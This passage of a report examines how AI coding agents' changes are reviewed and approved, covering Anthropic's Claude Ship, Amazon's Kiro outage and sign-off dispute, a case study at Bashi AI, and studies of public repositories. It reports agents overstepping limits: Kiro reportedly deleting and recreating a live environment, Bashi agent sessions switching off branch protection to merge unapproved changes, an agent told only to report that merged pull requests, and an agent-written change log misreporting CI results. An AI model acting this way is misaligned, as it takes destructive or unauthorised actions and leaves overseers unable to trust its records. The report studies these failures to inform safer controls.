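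None of the 3,000 changes caused an incident, so the true incident rate is probably below 0.1%, which is a stronger result than any of the smaller companies' trials produced. But people approved all the changes, so the result is evidence only about letting Claude write code while people approve it.

It is unclear how closely the engineers read the changes they reviewed. At 15 minutes each, 3,000 reviews would take 750 hours, or more than nine people working full-time for the whole sprint. For further protection, the engineers put risky changes behind feature flags and released the riskiest to employees first.

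The task suited agents unusually well because the team had a clear measure of success, which few customer bug reports provide. Timings varied too much from run to run to serve as a gate, so Claude counted the processor instructions the code executed. A CI check then rejected any change that raised the count.

### Claude Ship

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Ship, which offers customers a version of this process on GitHub. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes the product's three agents. Code Review looks for bugs. PR Steward repairs failed checks, resolves conflicts and responds to review comments, but cannot approve or merge. Claude Approvals can approve a change if a policy file in the repository allows it. PR Steward and Claude Approvals are in beta.

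A team writes the policy in ordinary language and can base decisions on Code Review's findings or on its own classifiers. If the policy allows it and GitHub's auto-merge is on, a pull request can merge without human intervention, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) notes. Claude may then have written, reviewed, repaired and approved the change.

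Anthropic recommends starting in a mode where Claude Approvals only reports what it would have decided. The trial can still cost money, because a policy that relies on Code Review triggers a paid review even in that mode. A team also learns little about missed bugs from the trial unless someone plants some, as Anthropic's own security team does.

The policy file belongs on the critical path, like any other merge rules. The `/ship` command, which has Claude open a pull request and look after it for up to seven days, has a related safeguard. It won't commit pending edits to files that set rules for Claude, to anything in the `.github` folder or to files whose names suggest secrets (Osmani, 2026, *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*). A developer has to commit those by hand. The safeguard covers only this command, so a team should still require a named owner's approval for the policy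 file.

In one example from Anthropic's own work, a customer misunderstood a documentation page about usage data. A product manager asked Claude Tag whether anyone was fixing it, and Claude Tag opened a pull request. Code Review found no blocking problems, a documentation reviewer signed off, Claude Approvals accepted the change, and it merged that evening. A documentation fix like this carries very little risk, but reviewers other than Claude Ship still checked it.

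Anthropic warns that the product "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*. The announcement also repeats the Claude Code team's figures on merges and reverts, but describes Claude's review as only one layer of that team's process. The team also has employees try new features first, releases them in stages and keeps an engineer on call to switch them off, safeguards that customers have to supply themselves.

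## Amazon: senior sign-off after outages

Most of the companies covered so far have been reducing the number of changes that a person must approve, but in March 2026 Amazon seemed to be adding an approval. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, an internal briefing note required junior and mid-level engineers to have a more senior engineer sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon denies having such a rule. The report came about three weeks after a separate dispute over what Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, could do to a live service.

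### Kiro and the December interruption

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, has a tool called Cost Explorer that shows customers what they are spending. In December 2025 the tool failed in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China, as Amazon confirmed in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Unnamed employees told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent Kiro make certain changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption.

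Amazon replied on 20 February 2026 that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. It said that any other tool, or an engineer working by hand, could have caused the same problem. As TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything. The two explanations are compatible, since the agent may have chosen a destructive command that the role allowed.

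The newspaper also reported a second incident involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that this incident affected AWS "entirely false". But according to the Financial Times, Amazon also said the incident had no effect on a "customer facing AWS service", which does not rule out an internal failure.

### Why a merge gate would not have stopped it

If the employees' account is right, Kiro acted directly on a running service, so there was no pull request for CI to test or a colleague to review. Even a rule requiring two senior approvals for every merge would have made no difference.

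A merge gate could have helped only if the team had allowed no other route to production. Many teams describe their infrastructure in files and let only the deployment system apply them. With that setup, Kiro would have had to propose the deletion in a pull request. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, writes that the agent used CloudFormation, the AWS service that builds infrastructure from such files. A reviewer could still miss the danger, because editing one line of a CloudFormation file can replace a working database with an empty one, so the gate would need to list everything the change would delete and require a person's approval whenever the list isn't empty.

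Tighter permissions address the problem more directly. An agent with its own role and no permission to delete anything cannot make this particular mistake. AWS says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but users choose which actions it may take, so an engineer in a hurry can loosen that limit.

Amazon's remedy was "mandatory peer review for production access". According to an account in the AI Incident Database, an engineer would normally have needed a colleague's approval for a production change, but Kiro's actions didn't trigger this requirement. The account is second-hand, though the remedy is consistent with it. How much the remedy helps depends on what the colleague approves. If they approve an engineer's access for an afternoon and the engineer lets an agent use it, they have approved commands that nobody has seen, much as Kim did at the web shop by adding the label "agent-ok". It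 would be much safer for the colleague to approve each destructive command.

One Amazon team has since described stricter limits in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026). The agent that investigates Kiro's own outages has read-only access to AWS accounts. It gathers evidence and recommends a next step, and the on-call engineer decides. About 97% of its tool calls only read data, so requiring approval for the rest takes little time. Such limits must hold even when an agent tries to get around them. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2* reports that a company scientist at an AWS conference in December 2026 described an experiment in which an agent tried to bypass restrictions to get a package it needed for a build.

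### The March briefing

Amazon's retail site and app failed for nearly six hours in early March 2026, leaving customers unable to check out or see prices. Amazon blamed a faulty "software code deployment". It was one of four high-severity incidents in a week, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, asked staff to attend a normally optional weekly meeting about the causes. Journalists saw some of the internal documents, and their reports conflict with what Amazon has said publicly:

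| Question | Internal documents, as journalists reported them | Amazon's public position |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI contribute? | "Gen-AI assisted changes" were a factor in a trend of incidents going back to the third quarter | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Do AI-assisted changes need senior sign-off? | Yes, if a junior or mid-level engineer makes them | No |
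| Why hold the meeting? | The site's availability had "not been good recently" | It was a routine weekly review |

The two accounts of AI's role may both be accurate, because the briefing described a pattern over several months, while Amazon was replying about outages within a single week. In the incident that involved AI, an engineer followed wrong advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. That advice seems to have been the first step, though Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. The Financial Times, which saw both versions of the briefing, reported that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. They may have been correcting an error or avoiding embarrassment.

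The newspaper's report and Amazon contradict each other about the sign-off rule. In one copy of the report, engineers "require" sign-off, which could describe an existing practice. In the version that Ars Technica ran, reproduced by SoylentNews (2026), they "will now require" it. Amazon told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, that engineers need no such approval. The note may have contained a proposal that Treadwell dropped, or a rule for only some teams. Some later coverage, such as The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, presents the rule as fact and leaves out Amazon's denial.

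NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, says Amazon also began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers must document each change to these systems and get two reviews before deployment. Amazon's denial of new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools may not cover the reset, which seems to apply to anyone who changes these systems.

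### Sorting changes by author and tool

The sign-off rule is an obvious one for a company to try, whether or not Amazon ever enforced it. It selects changes for senior approval by who wrote them and with what tool, regardless of what code they touch. At the web shop, a junior engineer who used an agent to correct "Shiping address" would have to wait while a senior colleague took time to check the spelling correction. The rule would not require this check for a senior engineer whose agent altered the price function, which the payment code depends on, or for a junior engineer who rewrote the refund code by hand. All three changes would still go through ordinary review.

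Experience presumably matters, because a senior engineer is more likely to notice when an agent has misunderstood a system. But in Meta's study of past outages, the best predictors included whether a change touched core services or a file involved in an earlier outage. The reported 90-day reset uses that kind of information, and so does a CODEOWNERS file.

The rule is also hard to apply to an agent that takes up issues by itself. If whoever assigned the issue counts as the author, a senior engineer could start 50 agents and none of their changes would need the extra approval. If the agent counts as the author, somebody has to assign it a rank.

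"AI-assisted" is a vague condition too. The engineer who followed the outdated wiki had help from an AI tool, but Amazon says no AI wrote any of the code. A rule covering only AI-written code would have missed the only incident Amazon links to an AI tool. A broader definition would soon cover almost all code changes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from near zero to about 90% in just over two years.

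A company would also depend on engineers to declare their use of AI, and they would have a reason to hide it if declaring it meant a longer wait. Amazon used to give employees a reason to exaggerate their use instead. It ranked them by how much they used AI tools, and some told 404 Media that they had cheated to climb the leaderboard, which the company has since closed.

### Twenty-five hours a day

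Suppose the rule applies to 100 changes a day and a senior engineer needs 15 minutes to read each one. That takes 25 hours a day, or 125 hours a week. If each senior engineer can spare eight hours a week, about what the typical developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues spent on review, the company needs 16 senior engineers who do no other reviewing. When a senior engineer replaces another reviewer, the total hours don't rise, but fewer people share the work.

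Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that senior review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, which is no longer true when an agent writes the code. At the December conference, AWS reported that the teams it studied eventually achieved a median fourfold gain in speed. If 100 changes a day became 400, the same rule would require 100 hours of review a day.

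Amazon may also have fewer people to review code changes. It cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, though the published totals don't show how many were senior engineers. Quinn objects that Amazon's remedies depend on the kind of people it has been laying off. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the outages.

If the hours aren't available, the reviewers have to read faster or let a queue build up. Suppose five of the 100 changes contain a serious fault, four of them among the 40 that touch important systems. Suppose also that a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each change finds half the faults, but only a fifth when spending six minutes.

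| What senior engineers read | Minutes per change | Hours a day | Serious faults stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 changes | 15 | 25 | 2.5 |
| All 100 changes | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| The 40 that touch important systems | 15 | 10 | 2 |

With only ten hours for reading, the company stops twice as many faults if it chooses what to read. These numbers are invented, and the advantage disappears if the company can't tell which systems are important. But a company that has just had several outages has a good idea of where to start.

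### What reviewers do under load

Research on reviewers supports the worry about speed, though it doesn't measure how many more problems reviewers miss when they have less time. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 41% of developers felt pressure to review faster and 31% found problems that the author should have caught, in both cases about half the time or more. The researchers conclude that a high volume of pull requests, combined with authors who don't look after their own changes, tires reviewers and leads to shallow or missed reviews. One developer described an AI-written fix with a problem that the team noticed only after the merge.

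Silent approvals are not always careless, though. At the company that He and colleagues studied, these approvals became more common as each reviewer's load grew, but later fixes and reverts both stayed flat.

Automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a machine's output, would further weaken the sign-off. The evidence for it in code review is mixed. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which participants saw the labels. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex code, which counts against automation bias. However, their eye movements suggested that they read no more thoroughly. The study didn't measure how many of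 the planted faults participants found, and participants had no queue of other changes to review.

If every sign-off took 60% longer because of the label, the 25 hours would become 40. In online discussions that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, practitioners describe a similar trade-off, in which scepticism about AI code makes reviews deeper but slower. Some also find reading AI code for hours more tiring than writing code themselves. Developers don't always check code they distrust, either. TechTarget reports that in a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code scanner, 96% did not trust AI code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. A junior engineer who knows that a senior colleague will read the change next may check even less.

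Giving the senior engineer an AI-written review to start from may not save time. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which such reviews shifted expert developers' attention and helped them find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones. The experts took just as long and felt no more confident. Wrong information can also spread from one step to the next. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that links a small interface change to the wrong issue. If the change's author accepts the link without checking, later agents summarise the change wrongly and choose a reviewer with the wrong expertise.

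Senior sign-off carries that last risk too. A senior engineer from another team may know less about a file than the mid-level engineer who maintains it. Some engineers complained about this in Meta's trial of an extra reviewer for its riskiest changes.

### The case for the rule

A company can introduce a sign-off rule the morning after an outage, whereas Meta's risk score required years of records linking incidents to changes, and even a list of protected paths takes time to write. During a run of outages, the company may not know what is causing them, and in that case a broad rule covers faults that nobody would have thought to list. The delay is also useful if it slows the flow of changes while engineers repair the systems that let one mistake spread.

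The rule also makes a named person responsible, and a senior engineer is better placed than a junior one to refuse a change when a manager wants it released. A senior reviewer who knew that the wiki was out of date might have stopped the engineer from following its advice, if the advice led to a change that needed approval. GitLab's *Redesign how your team ships software with AI agents* (2026), a vendor's guide, recommends a named person for every AI-assisted workflow but calls a checkpoint that nobody really uses worse than none, because it creates false confidence. The named person therefore needs enough time to read the changes. How the company judges its reviewers also matters, because a senior engineer whose manager counts reviews has a reason to approve quickly. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) published an October memo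 to Amazon's engineers which admits that some parts of the company had measured AI use or counted code changes and reviews, and calls such measures deeply flawed.

The rule makes most sense as a temporary way to collect the information needed to replace it. At 100 changes per working day, 90 calendar days of sign-offs would produce about 6,400 decisions. If senior engineers corrected or rejected 2% of the changes and recorded why, the company would have 128 examples of which systems and kinds of change need an experienced reviewer. It could then require senior approval for those, whether a person or an AI wrote the change, and drop the requirement for the rest.

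## Bashi AI: approvals that no one can trace to a person

An approval makes someone responsible only if that person gave it. At Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps credit funds assess borrowers, the technical lead's GitHub account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests in under three weeks, and AI agents submitted every approval. The technical lead's study of the case, *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), covers the 786 pull requests that the company merged in the twelve weeks to 16 October 2026 and links 657 of them to agents.

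### What SOC 2 asks for

Bashi's software reads confidential financial documents, and prospective clients asked how the company protects them. Software companies often answer with a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's controls. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) explains that these reports help customers judge whether the controls properly address the risks to the service. Only a licensed accounting firm can issue one. *SOC 2 Isn’t A Software Feature, It’s An Independent Attestation* (Wisnieski, 2026) stresses that the report is credible only if that firm has no stake in the company.

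The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, sets the criteria. Under CC8.1, the criterion for software changes, a company should authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. It doesn't require a second person to read each change. The company designs its own control, and the auditor judges whether the control meets the criterion and whether people followed it.

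The AICPA also publishes "points of focus", which suggest what a good control might include. One is separation of duties, which Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* summarizes as ensuring that nobody can approve or test their own work. But a company need not address every point of focus. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* says the company and its auditor should determine whether the controls materially meet the criteria. A company could therefore use controls other than a second human reader.

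Bashi chose the traditional rule, under which a change could reach the main branch or production only through a pull request that had passed a required CI check and been approved by someone other than its author. But GitHub can check only that the author and approver use different accounts, which ensures they are different people only if each account stands for one person.

### One login for many agents

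Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once, all under Manji's own GitHub login. One session kept track of the work and merged finished changes. Another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, while others wrote code. The two engineers also used their own accounts to run agents, so no agent had a separate account.

To find out what the agents had done, Manji downloaded GitHub's records of every pull request, review and check. Manji then searched the saved transcripts of about 2,200 agent sessions for commands that approve or merge, and matched each command to the event that followed it on GitHub. One of the 30 matches checked by hand was wrong. The transcripts come only from Manji's machine and go back only to 14 September, because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days.

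Manji directed the agents, manages the two engineers, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with Claude's help, so the account is not independent. But its main findings reflect badly on the company, unlike those in most companies' published accounts of automatic merging. An outsider could not have done the study, because the comparison needs private transcripts.

### A test of each merge

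Manji checked whether each merge had what the study calls the core gate property. The check takes three steps:

1. Find the exact version of the pull request that someone merged.
2. Look for an approval of that version, submitted before the merge from an account other than the author's. It must be that reviewer's latest verdict, and it must still have been valid at the merge.
3. Look up the runs of the required CI check on that version that started before the merge, and take the latest. It must have finished successfully before the merge.

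A merge has the property if it passes steps 2 and 3. Branch protection should guarantee this, but the test doesn't rely on branch protection, so it reveals merges that happened while protection was off or on branches that it didn't cover. Checking all 786 pull requests took only about a thousand automated requests to GitHub, so a team could easily run the test every night.

The property is a minimum standard. Step 3 uses only the latest test run, so a merge passes even if a flaky test failed twice and then succeeded by luck. Step 2 identifies the account that approved the change but doesn't show whether anyone read the code.

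The results below leave out 63 pull requests from a dependency bot:

| Period | Merges | Merged version approved first | Check passed first | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, 21 July to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, 3 to 16 October | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 |
| Enforced, main branch only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |

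During setup, administrators could merge without an approval and usually did, so only 26% of merges had both an approval and a passing CI check for the exact version merged. CI was rarely the reason the others fell short. In the transition week, the team followed the new rule except for urgent security repairs. From 3 October, every merge into the main branch met both conditions. Judged by GitHub's records alone, the control worked perfectly, though for only two weeks.

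### Why 71 approvals have no known author

An engineer's account had approved 192 of those 263 merges. The other 71, or 27%, had only an approval from the lead's account, and an agent session had submitted each of those approvals. GitHub displays them as ordinary approvals by the technical lead, so an auditor who picked 25 of the 263 merges at random would on average include about seven of these 71 and see nothing unusual about them.

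Sometimes Manji had decided to accept a change and a session only passed the decision on. At other times Manji told a session to review the code critically and left the judgement to it. Both produce the same entry on GitHub, and Manji kept no list of which was which, so nobody can now tell whether a person decided all, some or none of the 71 cases.

The value of the gate depended heavily on whether Manji had considered each change. Most of the lead account's approvals went through a script that submitted an approval only if every CI check had passed. If Manji had considered the change, the gate added a person's judgement to the test results, but otherwise it added only the opinion of a Claude session. In 57 of the 71 cases, the change carried a marker showing that an agent had worked on it. If a Claude session also decided to approve such a change, one agent had helped to write the code and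 another had submitted the approval, while GitHub showed two people checking each other.

The 192 approvals from the engineers' accounts may not all be human decisions either. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, and one engineer uses reviewer agents to draft reviews. That engineer reports checking the agents' findings and making the decision personally, but no one can establish that a person did the same for the 71 approvals.

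Auditors usually resolve doubts about an approval by asking the person who gave it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) argues that controls on code changes were built for people who remain available to explain what they did, whereas once an agent's session ends, nobody is left to ask. At Bashi, Manji was still available but could not say which approvals had been personal decisions. The transcripts can show what a session did before it approved a change, but not whether Manji had read the change. By default they also disappear within about a month, so most of them would be missing from an audit covering half a year.

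### Ways past the gate

Every agent that used Manji's login could approve and merge changes, and could also change branch protection. On 25 September one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later another session lifted it, merged nine pull requests without approval with its helper agents, and restored the rule after more than two hours. Four days later a script reduced the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and put the setting back after ten seconds. During the security repairs that followed, the merge script suspended enforcement before each merge and restored it immediately afterwards. Agent sessions made every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts.

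Some of this was legitimate, because the team had recorded the repairs as an emergency change, and under CC8.1 a later approval can be acceptable in an emergency. Of the 17 merges into the main branch or production that broke the rule that week, 13 received approval afterwards and 4 never did. The design's weakness is that suspending protection left so little trace. GitHub's settings show only the current state, so anyone who looked a minute before or after a merge would have found protection switched on. Bashi's GitHub plan did not give access to the audit log through the API, so Manji had to reconstruct the history from transcripts and a change log that agents had helped to write.

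That change log wrongly recorded four merges on 1 October as having passed CI. Somebody had restarted a failed job, and the merge script then read an overall summary of the pull request's checks instead of the result of the required check on the exact version. Three of the four had failed that check, and it had not started for the fourth. Enforcement was off at the time, so nothing else could stop the merges. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch that day, so the four changes probably did not cause the failure. But a company that gave the log to its auditor would have unknowingly passed on false evidence.

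An agent made the fastest merges outside the protected branches. Agents at Bashi often built a large change as a stack, a chain of pull requests that each merge into the branch of the one below instead of into the main branch. On 14 October, a redesign of the user interface was waiting as a stack of eight. One engineer approved all eight within ten minutes, with written comments on each. An agent session then merged the top seven in 58 seconds, working from the top down. Each merge changed the pull request below it, so six of the seven merged on approvals of an outdated version, before CI had started on the new one. CI ran about ten minutes later and passed on all six.

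These merges broke no rule, because Bashi's control covered only the main branch and production. The combined change, 1,325 lines in 56 files, then had to pass the gate as one pull request. GitHub cancelled the earlier approval, the engineer approved the new version, and the required check passed before the merge. The new approval came 34 minutes after the last of the seven merges, but reading the whole change at 400 lines an hour would have taken more than three hours. The engineer had already reviewed the parts, so a shorter review may have been enough, but no record shows how long the engineer spent on it. GitHub attributes the seven rapid merges to the technical lead, who did not perform them.

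An approval can also carry a condition that GitHub does not enforce. On 16 October one engineer approved two agent-built changes "with one precondition", that somebody fix a wrong figure which the software would otherwise treat as valid. Such an error is serious in software that helps funds decide whom to lend to. Because the condition was only in the review text, GitHub counted both reviews as full approvals, and both changes merged through the lead's account without the fix. The engineer later proposed the fix separately for one of them. A formal request for changes would have blocked the merge until the engineer withdrew it.

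Written instructions failed in a similar way, because nothing enforced them. In August Manji's team gave an agent a research task and told it to report and take no action. It merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The team found out from a routine query, not from the agent's report. Manji and the agents responded to such mistakes by writing 45 rules in under three weeks for later sessions to read. Only 3 had a technical mechanism to enforce them, and 7 had a partial one. The other 35 were text that a later session might never receive.

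People shared passwords, wrote careless scripts and ignored written rules long before coding agents existed. Manji argues that agents run into these weaknesses many times a day while acting under a person's name.

### When the engineers found review useful

Manji asked the two engineers, whom the study calls E1 and E2, five questions about their reviews. When asked to rate from 1 to 5 whether they had read and understood every changed line, E1 answered 3 and E2 answered 4. E1 has agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review, then checks what they found and decides whether to block the change. This saves effort, but a person who checks only the agents' findings may not notice problems the agents missed.

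E1 and E2 both said that review helped most when they tested a change against something outside the edited lines. E1 ran one new test five times, and it failed three times although CI had passed. If the test really failed 60% of the time, a single CI run would have had a 40% chance of passing, and the merge would then have satisfied the gate property. Somebody corrected the test before the merge. E2 mentioned trying boundary values, which at the web shop would mean placing an order of exactly €50 to see whether delivery is free. E2 said review added little when it meant reading only the changed lines, "like a model would".

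E1 also saw little value in approving a change again after a routine update that left its edited lines unchanged, and described doing so as "close to zero effort". Reviewers have to repeat approvals because each one is tied to an exact version. From 28 September, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals, affecting a quarter of the pull requests. It cancelled 29 of them because the branch had been updated to match the main branch. The rule prevents an agent from adding new code unnoticed after a review, but reviewers also get used to clicking "approve" without looking. A merge queue could reduce the repetition because it leaves the pull request itself unchanged.

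Two people who report to the study's author are too few to support a general conclusion. But their answers suggest that a reviewer with 15 minutes might learn more by trying the change on real data, which CI and a reviewer agent may not have, than by reading every line again.

### Giving agents their own identity

Manji mainly recommends recording who made a decision separately from which account carried it out. Each agent role would have its own GitHub identity, so that nobody could mistake its approval for a person's. The rule that counts approvals must also exclude agents, because an agent that is allowed to open pull requests on GitHub may also review them. A CODEOWNERS file that lists only people, as the web shop's does, excludes agents if branch protection requires an owner's approval. Agents could still leave useful comments.

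The arrangement fails if an agent can log in as one of the people on the list. If Amara let an agent use her account at the web shop, GitHub would count its approval of a login change as hers. Agents must not have access to credentials that can approve changes or permission to change branch protection. A review note that reads "Amara approved this" doesn't prove she did if the agent can write the note. Help Net Security's *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (2026) reports similar guidance for companies that handle card payments, which is that a person should formally accept responsibility for an AI system's output and independent controls should enforce the system's limits.

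Manji also wants every piece of evidence labeled with the version it refers to. Merge scripts should read the required check on that version, not a summary. Teams should log each change to the protection settings, with the reason and who made it, and decide which branches the gate covers. A company that moves its main tests to the stage between merge and deployment, as Anthropic has done, needs to collect its evidence there too.

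| Remedy | Status at Bashi when the study ended |
|---|---|
| Merge scripts read the required check on the exact version | In use |
| Test every merge for the gate property on a schedule | Run once, for the study |
| Separate identities for agents, with approval and protection settings for people only | Untested |
| Someone other than the last person to push must approve | Untested |
| Each review and merge names the agent session behind it | Untested |
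| Review and test rules for stack branches, if their merges must carry evidence | Untested |

Three days after the study's cutoff, agents were still using the lead's account. The company plans to introduce the four untested remedies before its auditor examines the controls.

The proposals would also take more of the lead's time. If Manji had personally spent 15 minutes on each of the 86 approvals, they would have taken about 21 hours, or 8 hours a week. That is feasible, but 15 minutes is short for changes of this size. A pull request that Manji presents as typical had 922 changed lines. Reading 86 pull requests of that size at 400 lines an hour would take almost 200 hours, or more than 70 hours a week. Manji therefore advises teams to state what a person's approval means. For E1, it means that the person checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, not necessarily that they read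 every line.

### What auditors accept

A company can also tell its auditors openly that an AI approves some changes. *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included*, from the software company Mirage, describes a policy the company worked out with its auditors, Richey May. Mirage's code changes per employee had risen by 146% in a year, and pull requests were waiting for a human reviewer.

Mirage sorts changes by file path. Changes to infrastructure, login, encryption, database migrations, dependencies and the merge rules themselves are high risk and need approval from a person who didn't write them. Other changes need only the approval of a reviewer agent that runs on Claude. The system treats any answer from the agent other than a clear approval, including a conditional approval, as a request for changes. This rule would have stopped the conditional approvals at Bashi if an agent had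 given them. Every Friday, people review all of the week's AI-approved merges.

Mirage's agent submits its approvals through a dedicated bot account, and the system labels each pull request the agent approves. An auditor can therefore list every change that merged without human review and check that people looked at it later. Bashi's approvals may have involved more human judgement than Mirage's, but Bashi cannot prove it. Mirage is in a stronger position for an audit because it follows the control it describes.

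The weekly review makes the policy easier to defend, but it limits how much time the team saves. Suppose 100 AI-approved changes merge in a week and a person needs 15 minutes to read each one. Friday's review then takes 25 hours, as long as reviewing the same changes before they merged. Changes no longer wait for a person, which may be very valuable, but the team saves reading time only if it reads less carefully after the merge. A fault that merges just after one Friday's review can also stay in the code for a week, and it could leak customers' data throughout that time.

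An auditor's agreement to a policy is also weaker evidence than a clean report after months of operation. It shows only that one accounting firm thinks the design can satisfy CC8.1, and doesn't show whether the reviewer agent catches enough faults. Intercom, too, discussed automatic approval with its auditors before it let a language model decide. Practice still seems unsettled. On the user forum of the compliance company Vanta, RK asked in *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management* whether anyone had passed an audit with no human approver for some changes, and what evidence the auditor had wanted.

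The AICPA published a draft revision of the SOC 2 criteria in October 2026, with comments open until 15 January 2027. According to Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, the draft adds points of focus on subjects such as AI governance, prompt manipulation and automated decisions. If the AICPA approves it, the new version will apply to audits that start on or after 31 December 2027. O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, reports that the AICPA is also revising its rules for the system description, the part of a SOC 2 report in which a company explains how its systems work.

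Bashi intends to disclose the agent-submitted approvals in its system description. By the study's cutoff, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production, where Manji expects an auditor to test them. No auditor has yet judged whether the disclosure is enough.

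## Public repositories: how agents' changes are merged and what becomes of them

Manji needed private transcripts to find out which of Bashi's approvals had been submitted by agents. Public repositories don't include transcripts, but anyone can examine their pull requests, and researchers have studied tens of thousands written by agents. These projects did not choose to publish their results, so the studies avoid one weakness of the companies' own reports. The studies' main weakness is that GitHub records what an account did, but not whether anyone read the code.

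### Finding the agents' work

Most of the studies use AIDev, a collection of about 930,000 pull requests by agents. Researchers usually use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users). *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents in AIDev are identified by their bot accounts, by labels that their platforms add, or by details in the commits.

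Agents that leave none of these traces are missing from the data. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of public activity, gives exact counts only for agents that work through their own accounts. It estimates others from signs that a developer can switch off, and large estimates can vary by 30% to 40% between runs. Some agents work entirely under the developer's name and cannot be counted. The "human" pull requests in these studies therefore probably include some AI-written code.

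The data are also lopsided. OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of the 33,596 pull requests, and half of the total comes from 22 repositories. One of them, mochilang/mochi, supplied 8,913. No other agent has that many in the whole dataset, so Codex probably wrote most of those. An average over all the pull requests therefore partly describes how a few developers used Codex. Comparing two agents often means comparing two sets of projects, because 285 of the 392 repositories in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) received pull requests from only one agent.

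Nearly all the data come from the first seven months of 2025. Newer data have large gaps because GitHub doesn't supply complete file lists for very large pull requests. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, found that in a later version of AIDev, the share of pull requests without usable file data rose from zero in January 2025 to 66% in March 2026. Agents have improved greatly since mid-2025, so the findings about code quality are out of date. The findings about how people handle agents' work may be less outdated, though Agarwal and colleagues found that review habits changed within months.

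Few of these pull requests came from a pipeline like the web shop's, where an issue starts the agent. Copilot's are the main exception. In the sample that Siddiq and colleagues examined closely, 81% of Copilot's pull requests were linked to an existing issue, compared with 2.4% of Codex's.

### Who decides on a merge

The results of three studies seem incompatible. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) found that bot accounts carried out only 54 merges among 29,585 pull requests. Amplifying found that 44.3% of 230 pull requests merged in May and June 2026 had no human reviewer. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) found that a single person both reviewed and edited the agent's work in 78.9% of 25,264 pull requests (77% by the study's own counts).

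All three descriptions can fit the same pull request. Suppose the sole maintainer of a small library asks Claude Code for a fix, reads it, corrects one line, opens a pull request and merges it. Chung and Hassan would record a human merge, because a person's account performed it. Amplifying would record no reviewer, because authors can't review their own pull requests. Raida would record one person doing everything.

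Chung and Hassan looked for merges that no person had decided on. In 33 of the 54 cases, somebody had reviewed the change before the bot merged it. The other 21, or 0.07% of all the pull requests, had no recorded review. They treat this share as an upper limit on autonomous merging because people may have set up some of those merges in advance with auto-merge.

It is an upper limit only for bots that use their own accounts. The study classifies accounts by type and name, so an agent that uses a person's login counts as that person. The seven merges that an agent made at Bashi in under a minute would therefore count as human. Chung and Hassan also found that 76.5% of the Codex pull requests went straight from writing to a final outcome with no recorded review.

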